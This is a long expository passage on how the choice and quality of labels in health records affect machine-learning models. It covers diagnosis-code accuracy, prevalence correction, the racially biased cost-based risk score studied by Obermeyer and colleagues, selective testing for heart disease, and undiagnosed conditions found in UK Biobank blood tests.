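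In *Identification of idiopathic inflammatory myopathy research cohorts*, Allenzara, Stachowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 studies of codes for myositis, a group of rare diseases in which the muscles become inflamed. Requiring the code more than once raised the positive predictive value and lowered sensitivity. One of the most accurate rules required two codes at least three months apart. A single code may record a suspicion that was later ruled out by a test, while a second code months later suggests that the diagnosis was not ruled out. But the rule also excludes patients who had myositis and died, moved away or changed insurer before the second visit.

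Looking further back in patients' records finds more true cases but also wrongly flags more people. When Pan counted a hypertension code from any hospital stay in the previous five years, sensitivity rose from 29.5 to 66.3 percent, while specificity fell from 97.5 to 89.3 percent.

Which error is worse depends on what the code is used for. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to favour specificity when a code defines a study's outcome and positive predictive value when it selects the participants. A developer who needs a few thousand reliable examples of a disease can use a strict rule, provided they do not label the patients it rejects as disease-free.

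### From the share with a code to the share with the disease

Positive predictive value drops when a condition is rarer, so a developer can't assume that a value measured at one hospital will hold at another. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10 percent have a disease, a code with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent would mark 80 true cases and 18 false ones, giving a positive predictive value of 82 percent. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the value would be only 29 percent. In the Alberta hospitals in 2022, the specificity for paralysis was 99.4 percent, but reviewers found paralysis in only 0.4 percent of patients and confirmed just 6.7 percent of the codes.

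The share of patients with the code is called the apparent prevalence. In the example, it is 9.8 percent when the true prevalence is 10 percent. The two figures are close because the errors nearly cancel in the total. The records miss 20 true cases and add 18 false ones, so 38 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. When the true prevalence is 1 percent, the apparent prevalence is 2.78 percent, nearly three times the true figure.

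Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct such figures. Their formula comes from the equation in the previous section for the share of patients with a code. Rearranged, that equation reads

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving it for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

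With an apparent prevalence of 9.8 percent, the estimated true prevalence is (0.098 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.078 / 0.78, which is 10 percent. With an apparent prevalence of 2.78 percent, it is 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1 percent. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the denominator is zero and the formula fails, because the code is no better than chance.

For rare diseases the result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. With the same apparent prevalence of 2.78 percent, a developer who assumes a specificity of 99 percent instead of the correct 98 gets an estimate of 2.3 percent, which looks reasonable but is more than double the right answer. At 97 percent the formula gives a negative number, which at least alerts the developer to a problem. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for the method, warns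 that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

The error rates also have to come from similar records. In the 2022 Alberta data, 14.5 percent of patients had a hypertension code. With the sensitivity and specificity measured in 2003, the formula gives an estimated true prevalence of 18 percent, but the reviewers found hypertension in 44 percent. Differences between groups of patients cause the same problem. *Variation in multimorbidity estimates due to clinical coding* (2026), which covers 7.2 million adults in England, found that estimates of how many people have several conditions depended heavily on the coding system, with the largest discrepancies among younger adults and ethnic minority groups. A researcher comparing groups therefore needs enough charts from each.

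Even with a perfect correction, the developer learns only that 10 percent of patients have the disease, not which labels are wrong.

### When the chart is wrong too

All of these figures treat the reviewers' answers as the truth, but charts also contain mistakes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients of three US health systems who could read their clinicians' notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1 percent said they had found a mistake, and 42.3 percent of those considered it serious. The researchers could classify 356 of the mistakes that patients called very serious. Mistakes in diagnoses were the most common kind, with 98. One patient's notes mentioned a lung cancer that the patient had never had. Another patient had complained of breathing trouble for months, but the notes from each visit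 described normal breathing.

The 21.1 percent is a share of patients, not of notes, and patients who had read four or more notes reported mistakes far more often than those who had read one. Only about a fifth of those invited answered the survey, and people who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* points out that some reported errors may be disagreements between patient and clinician. On the other hand, patients can't report a disease that neither they nor their clinicians know about.

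Omissions in the chart make the codes look more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, physicians write it down for 70 of them, and coders code 56 of the 70. Reviewers who search the charts for the diagnosis will find 70 cases and report a sensitivity of 80 percent, when the true figure is 56 percent. High agreement between reviewers doesn't reveal the omissions, because they read the same incomplete charts. Reviewers who count patients without the disease as cases can cause the opposite error. If coders had caught 80 of the 100 true cases, and reviewers counted those 100 plus 50 uncoded patients with a milder complaint, sensitivity would appear to be 53 percent.

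Reviewers can partly make up for omissions by looking for evidence of the disease instead of its name. The German physicians checked the charts for infection and signs of organ failure, and so found sepsis in patients whose clinicians had never written the word. This works only if somebody took the necessary measurements. About 3 percent of charts lacked the information to apply the older definition of sepsis, and 6.5 percent lacked it for the newer one.

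Researchers can also check codes against a source outside the chart. Khokhar, Jette and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in *Systematic review of validated case definitions for diabetes*. Half compared codes with medical records, and half with surveys of patients. Surveys have their own errors, and people with poorly controlled diabetes tend to under-report it. The reviewers would prefer a blood test, which researchers seldom use for this, but they note that the diagnostic thresholds have shifted over the past 20 years. A blood test also doesn't help with patients who were never tested. Published results are hard to compare because studies use different standards. The 11 myositis studies used five, including expert opinion and muscle biopsy.

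Reviewers can record any doubt that remains. *Establishment of reliable identification algorithms for acute heart failure* sorted patients into true, suspected and other cases, then calculated the accuracy of each rule twice, first counting suspected cases as non-cases and then counting them as true. If the two results are close, the doubtful charts hardly matter. If they are far apart, researchers should report the whole range, which could be wide for a diagnosis as uncertain as TIA.

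## Checking whether the label measures the thing wanted

Labels that pass a validation study can still measure the wrong thing, like the accurate cost ledger in the first section. To find this fault, a developer has to compare the label with the model's purpose.

Outsiders can seldom make that comparison for a commercial product, because companies keep their algorithms and training data private. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made it for an algorithm that American hospitals were already using. They had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the label it was trained to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients.

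### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital used this prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients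 above the 55th.

The researchers checked whether patients with equal scores had equal need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

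The 46.5 percent measures how large the gap was, and a better algorithm would probably not reach it. The simulation relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the cutoff never gained a place.

### Why accurate predictions of cost understated need

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.

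As a simplified example, suppose a White patient with n conditions costs $3,000 × n a year and a Black patient with the same number costs $1,800 less. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. If a model predicts every cost exactly, White patients will qualify with four conditions, but Black patients will need an average of 4.6, because 3,000 × 4.6 − 1,800 = 12,000. Better cost predictions can't close this gap, because the predictions are already perfect. A reward model can fail in the same way if it accurately predicts raters' preference for long answers.

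Black patients in the study cost less than equally ill White patients, but the raw averages did not show this shortfall. On average, Black patients cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. A developer who looked only at the average costs might have expected a cost label to favour Black patients.

Insured patients can still face barriers to care, such as having no transport to the clinic or being unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to the relationship between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Spending fits these explanations, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs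 for emergency visits and dialysis.

A standard audit would have missed this. Auditors often test *calibration*, which means checking whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Here, Black and White patients with the same score had similar average costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients'.

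The industry judged its products in much the same way. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such tools, warns that no basic check will reveal a badly chosen label. Someone has to specify what the algorithm should predict and then test the algorithm against that.

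### Three labels for the same patients

Cost is a tempting label. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called it a very efficient summary of a person's health care needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. It is also a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money.

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

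The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model scored highest. The middle columns show those patients' share of all costs and conditions in the test data.

| Label the model learned | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
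| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar. The best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points in each of the middle columns, while the Black share of the group varies by 12.6 points, almost doubling from lowest to highest. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures could easily have chosen total cost as the label without seeing how much that choice changed the group's racial makeup.

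"Similar" slightly overstates how close the two models' results are. The patients picked by the cost model had 10.5 percent of all the chronic conditions, while those picked by the conditions model had 14.8 percent. A hospital trying to reach the sickest patients would therefore cover over a quarter fewer chronic conditions with the cost model, which matters even if the hospital has no interest in race.

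Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could in principle have corrected the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling the same number of people at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions within each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

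### Whether the condition count is any better

The evidence so far rests on counts of chronic conditions, which come partly from diagnosis codes. Codes miss many cases, as the Alberta hospitals showed, and they probably miss more in people who see doctors less often. If so, the count understates how sick the Black patients were, and the real gap at a given score is larger than one condition. But the error could also go the other way, because someone who often ends up in an emergency department may collect codes that an equally ill person with a good family doctor does not.

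Laboratory results and vital signs help settle this, because they don't depend on a coder. The researchers compared blood pressure, cholesterol, and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the same risk score, Black patients had worse results. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The team estimated from earlier research that these differences correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6 and 30 percent, respectively.

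The 2019 article says this pattern held for every measure at every score. The later playbook says only that it held for most laboratory values and most scores. It also notes that these measures have their own bias, since hospitals have results only for the patients who turn up. Even so, it is hard to see how coding habits could have produced the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar, so the objection about codes does little to weaken the main finding.

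The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that none of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from a place. The hospital wants to give places to the patients who will gain most, and it assumes that these are the patients with the greatest need. Suppose one patient would spend ten nights in hospital next year without the programme and nine with it, while another would spend five without it and two with it. The second patient would gain more from a place despite having less need.

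Avoidable cost may be the closest measure of who would benefit from a care-management programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Someone with badly controlled diabetes may therefore gain much more from them than someone with six stable conditions.

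The study therefore shows that cost ranks patients poorly by need, but not that choosing patients by their number of conditions would prevent more illness. But defending the cost label on these grounds would require arguing that Black patients benefit less from the programme than equally ill White patients. The researchers tested whether the programme's effects differed by race and found no sign that they did.

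### What the developer and later researchers did

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and they judged it by a measure of health.

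The article did not name the company, but the press identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on October 25, 2019. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but the problem was that the model predicted cost instead of need for care. The company added, in a copy of the article held by the AI Incident Database, that the algorithm was only one of many data elements. The hospital did use it that way, but judging by the enrolment figures, the other elements seem to have changed little.

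*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same pattern beyond one company's customers, in a nationally representative survey. Among the 10% of people with the highest medical expenses, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and models trained to predict high expenses reproduced the difference.

To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released an artificial dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of the hospital's real records. Other researchers have analysed this dataset, but their studies draw on the same evidence, so they are not independent replications.

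Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients for enrolment.

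This is surprising, because extra information usually improves a model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain it with an example from policing, where the label is arrest and the true label is crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model given the neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crimes worse.

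They also prove a general rule. Let Y be the true label, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible extra input. Under certain conditions, such as a model that is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The bar means "among people with the same X". In the policing example, people with the same arrest record who live in more heavily policed areas have more future arrests but commit fewer future crimes, so the developer should leave the neighbourhood out. A developer can calculate the covariance with the proxy from the data but usually has to guess the covariance with the true label, though a small sample with true labels would help.

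Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found that the programme may also have changed the label. They counted patients above the 55th percentile for cost as high-cost, and those above the 55th percentile for chronic conditions as high-need. As a label for high need, high cost had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 63 percent over all 48,784 records. In the 452 records of enrolled patients, sensitivity was 87 percent and specificity was 36 percent.

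One explanation is that nurses who watch patients closely send them for more care, which raises their costs at any given level of illness. Another is that the hospital enrolled people who were already expensive for reasons not recorded in the data. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two, because enrolment was not random. They don't think the result threatens the original finding about race, because the programme's effects did not differ between Black and White patients. But if the first explanation is right, a developer who retrains the model after a programme starts will be training it partly on costs that the programme created.

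### When the patient is a better source than the expert

In the cost study, the remedy was to replace a billing record with something closer to a clinical measurement. Clinical judgment does not always make the better label, however, as a 2021 study of knee pain shows. Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the cost study, conducted the knee study with three other researchers.

Radiologists use X-rays to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The additional pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

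The team had X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict from the image how much pain the patient reported in that knee, and used the radiologists' grades only as a secondary training target. They then tested the network on 1,295 people whose images they had held out of training.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9 percent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43 percent. Much of the pain that the grade left unexplained therefore corresponded to something visible in the X-ray.

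The network could have been detecting a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers checked for this, and the network's score also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within each racial group. They also trained a version on no Black patients, and it explained less of the racial gap than versions trained on equally large but more diverse samples.

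Another objection is that they tested the network on reported pain, which it had learned to predict, while the radiologists' grade was designed to describe joint damage. Their follow-up data provide a fairer test. Among people with the same pain at the start, those whose network score was worse by one standard deviation had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The network's score also weakly predicted whether the radiologists' grade would get worse.

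The network still explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using. If surgeons judged severity by its score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11 to 22 percent, but it is unknown whether those operations would relieve the pain.

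The radiologist's grade is a good label for a developer who wants to know how damaged a joint looks. The patient's own report is better for finding people whose knees hurt, even though it is subjective and no second reader can confirm it.

### Choosing a label by looking at who gets selected

Before comparing labels, a developer has to name the decision the model will inform, which can be harder than it sounds. In an example from Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, an auditor asks a hospital team what its algorithm predicts, and the team answers "risk". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost, and ask further questions to learn that the team uses it to fill places in a care programme.

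The decision also determines which errors matter most. In a care programme with few places, giving one to the wrong person means someone else goes without. In an emergency department, nurses decide who needs a first assessment. The assessment is quick, so missing an emergency is much worse than assessing someone unnecessarily. When the playbook's team studied triage at a large medical centre, they asked emergency physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. The existing triage score, which depends partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use, caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

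The next step is to list the candidate labels and write down what else affects each of them. A clinic that wants to predict who will choose to skip an appointment has records of everyone who missed one, including those who could not get there. A developer who wants to predict the onset of heart failure has the date someone billed for it. The cost of care depends on need, but also on access, prices and how readily a doctor orders tests.

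The developer can then train one model for each label, with the same patients and inputs, and see whom each model selects. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and 300 places, and is choosing between total cost and chronic conditions as the label. Both models select the same 180 patients, and each selects 120 whom the other leaves out. Those 180 will get a place under either label, so the hospital needs to examine only the other 240.

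To compare the two groups of 120, the hospital needs an outcome that neither model was trained on and that it can record in the same way for everyone. Each model would win if judged by the label it was trained on, whether cost or conditions. The hospital could invite all 240 patients to have their blood pressure measured. If 36 of the patients chosen only by the cost model have uncontrolled blood pressure, compared with 60 of those chosen only by the conditions model, that is a reason to prefer conditions as the label. A single measure can mislead, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with others, such as blood sugar or deaths.

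It should also check whether people from different groups who have the same score do equally well on these outcomes. This comparison revealed the bias in the cost label, and it may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on data from the cost study, using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It concluded that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

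These comparisons still measure need. To measure benefit, the hospital could draw lots for the 120 remaining places among the 240 disputed patients, and later compare those who got a place with those who did not. It might find that a place reduces average nights in hospital from 4.0 to 3.8 for patients chosen only by the cost model, and from 3.0 to 2.2 for those chosen only by the conditions model. The second group would then benefit more from the places, even though the first needs more hospital care. With only about 60 people on each side of each comparison, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the hospital would have to combine several years of results or find other hospitals willing to draw lots too.

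## Allowing for people who were never tested

The blood test results used as evidence against the cost score existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the tests. Diagnosis codes are incomplete in a similar way. A patient without a code for diabetes may be healthy, may have diabetes that nobody has tested for, or may have had an abnormal result that never led to a code. In most training sets, all three cases are labeled 0.

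Testing also differs between groups. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, at 10.3 percent of White patients' visits and 9.5 percent of Black patients' visits. But they ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, more often for Black patients, at 19.3 percent of visits compared with 17.2 percent for White patients. A developer therefore can't assume that one group gets too few tests of every kind.

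Labels are *selective* when an outcome is visible only for people whom an earlier decision-maker chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where researchers can observe failure to return to court only among defendants whom the judge released. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

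### What testing rates can and cannot correct

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 80 who are ill, and the test for the illness is never wrong. Doctors test half of group A and a quarter of group B, choosing at random. They find 40 cases in A and 20 in B, so the recorded prevalence is 4 percent in A and 2 percent in B, although the true figure is 8 percent in both. A model trained on these labels will learn that people in group A have twice the risk of people in group B.

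This bias is easy to correct. When doctors test at random, the share of cases they test equals the share of people they test, so dividing 4 percent by a half and 2 percent by a quarter gives 8 percent both times.

Suppose instead that doctors test the same numbers of people but choose those who look sickest. They find 72 of the 80 cases in group A and 48 of the 80 in group B, so the recorded prevalence is 7.2 percent in group A and 4.8 percent in group B. Dividing by the testing rates gives 14.4 and 19.2 percent, which is far too high and makes group B look sicker than group A. The correct divisors are the shares of ill people whom doctors tested, 90 and 60 percent, but calculating them requires knowing how many ill people the doctors did not test.

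A developer could try to correct for the doctors' choices by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains why this fails when doctors act on something that the data omit, such as how pale a patient looks. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything the doctors act on. If every doctor sends a certain kind of patient home untested, the data contain no tested patients of that kind to weight more heavily.

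### Heart attacks that doctors did not look for

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a working paper later published in a journal in 2022, presents a way to judge decisions about untested patients. It uses data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery after 2.9 percent of visits, using either a stress test or catheterisation, an invasive procedure that shows the arteries on X-ray. Of the tested patients, 14.6 percent received a stent or bypass operation, which counted as a positive result.

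The researchers trained a model to predict positive results from information the hospital had at the start of the visit, then applied it to patients they had held out of training. Over-testing was easier to study, because tested patients have results. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1 percent had a positive result, compared with 55 percent in the highest tenth. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is below a common limit of $150,000, but 62 percent of the tests exceeded that limit.

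Doctors also left most high-risk patients untested, including over 60 percent of those in the top risk group. This could have been the model's mistake, since doctors see things that are not in its data. Taken at face value, its predictions implied 2,738 positive results among the high-risk untested patients, about ten times the 266 that tests had found in the held-out data. The researchers considered this implausible. When they added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of those patients, so the doctors evidently had good reasons for many of their decisions not to test.

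The researchers therefore checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. A missed blockage can lead to a late diagnosis with heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 percent. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1 percent had such an event, but the rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk band, which contained 0.15 percent of these patients.

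Doctors may have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail to treat. The researchers had already excluded people with signs of frailty or recognised heart damage. They then looked only at untested patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3 percent still had an adverse event.

These outcomes show that the patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, the researchers used differences between shifts. Some triage teams' patients are more likely to get a test, and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive. After adjusting for time of arrival and predicted risk, patients on high-testing shifts did no better on average. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about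 a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

That is a surprisingly large effect. In the researchers' example of a Monday evening, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9 percent of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts 16.8 percent. Three more tests per hundred patients would hardly prevent two or three deaths. The real gap in testing may be wider, because a shift's measured testing rate captures only part of the variation. But chance may have exaggerated the effect, or the teams that tested more may also have been more careful in other ways. The researchers reply that better general care should have helped low-risk patients too, and they saw no such benefit. This is somewhat reassuring, though careful staff might also make the most difference to the sickest patients.

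The amount of under-testing is also uncertain. Depending on which patients the researchers assumed would benefit, the missing tests equaled between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the tests doctors had performed. The evidence that doctors both over-test and under-test is much stronger, and the researchers found the same pattern in 4.4 million Medicare visits. They also found that doctors gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Heart attack labels are therefore probably missing most often for patients with unusual symptoms.

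### How selective testing can reverse a prediction

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model was still useful for untested patients, because those with higher predicted risk had more adverse events. Other models have not shown this pattern. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on the ECGs of catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time. The models did it 74 to 77 percent of the time among catheterised patients, but only 38 to 48 percent of the time among untested patients, for whom the outcome was an adverse event within 30 days.

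An invented example shows how a model can do worse than guesswork. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have a disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors test 100 of these patients because of worrying symptoms and find 45 of the cases. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 30 percent of them are ill. Doctors test 800 of these, and 30 percent of the results are positive. A model trained on the tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, will estimate a 45 percent risk for a normal ECG and a 30 percent risk for an abnormal one. But among untested patients, the risk is 0.6 percent with a normal ECG and 30 percent with an abnormal one.

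Schubert and colleagues reproduced this reversal in a simulation, where it occurred only when testing was selective and the ECG often failed to show the disease. Weighting the patients by everything that had influenced the doctors prevented the reversal, but weighting them by their ECGs did not.

The researchers also trained models on a Chinese dataset of catheterised patients, each with a different diagnosis as the label. The model for completely blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, scored 71 percent for adverse events in the untested American patients. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 31 percent. This fits the explanation, but a simpler one may be that the unstable angina model learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, because patients with heart attacks counted as negatives in its training data.

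### Comparing groups when most cases are missing

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a condition is more common in one group than another. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, developed a method for this called PURPLE. Violence by a partner is a hard case, because doctors identify only about a quarter of the victims. The method splits the chance of a recorded diagnosis into two parts:

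P(diagnosis | symptoms, group) = P(condition | symptoms) × P(diagnosis | condition, group)

Suppose that among women with the same symptoms, doctors record violence for 4 percent in one group and 2 percent in another. If the same symptoms imply the same risk in both groups, doctors must be recognising cases twice as often in the first. The true risk might be 8 percent, with recognition rates of 50 and 25 percent, or 16 percent, with rates of 25 and 12.5 percent. The data can't show which. But the researchers can still compare the groups by averaging the estimated risk over each group's symptoms and dividing one average by the other, because the unknown factor cancels out.

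The method requires three assumptions:

- Every recorded case is a true case.
- Within a group, every true case is equally likely to receive a diagnosis, whatever the symptoms.
- The same symptoms imply the same risk in every group.

When applied to a national sample of US emergency visits by women, the method estimated that partner violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as among other patients. Its estimates of violence also fell as income in the patient's area rose, in line with earlier research. The uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent relationship with income, which suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women.

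If the same symptoms imply a risk that is higher by a constant factor in the worse-affected group, the third assumption fails and the method underestimates the disparity. Users can also check whether a more flexible model fits the diagnoses better. If it does, at least one assumption is wrong. The second assumption is the most doubtful, since doctors probably recognise violence more readily from a black eye than from headaches. If this difference is the same in every group, the check won't reveal it, because the formula will assign a higher risk to the easily recognised symptoms and still fit the data.

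### What blood tests for everyone revealed

UK Biobank, a large British research study, took blood from its participants when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The condition was missing from the records of 19 percent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32 percent of those with poor kidney function and 62 percent of those with anaemia.

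Many of these people were tested, but their condition was not recorded. Among those with no record of it during follow-up, 70 percent of the kidney group and 42 percent of the anaemia group later had an abnormal result at their family doctor's practice. Some doctors may have decided that a borderline result did not need a diagnosis, and one abnormal result does not prove a lasting disease.

Recording was also far from random. The researchers used participants' earlier records to predict who would have a diabetes code. Among people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 20 percent of the tenth predicted least likely to have a code had one, compared with 98 percent of the tenth predicted most likely. Doctors recorded anaemia within five years more often in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived, and more often in non-white than in white participants, which a developer might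 not expect.

The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, then used each model to choose which tenth of the people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer cases than the others. For anaemia, they needed 15 tests to find each case, compared with 11 for the models trained on blood results and 33 for random testing.

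### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Follow-up of untested people, and an event that missed cases often lead to | The event may have other causes or take years |
| Quasi-random variation in testing | Staff who test at different rates, see similar patients and affect outcomes only through testing | No information about people whom nobody would test |
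| Testing a random sample | A test safe enough for people with no apparent need of it | Large samples for rare diseases |
| Bounds | Counts of tested people and cases, plus any assumptions that narrow the range | The range may be too wide to act on |

Later outcomes work best when they don't depend on another doctor's decision, so deaths work better than later diagnosis codes. In the UK Biobank study, doctors recorded 81 percent of the missed diabetes cases within five years but only 31 percent of the missed anaemia cases. Among anaemia models trained on four kinds of label, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who had anaemia at enrolment.

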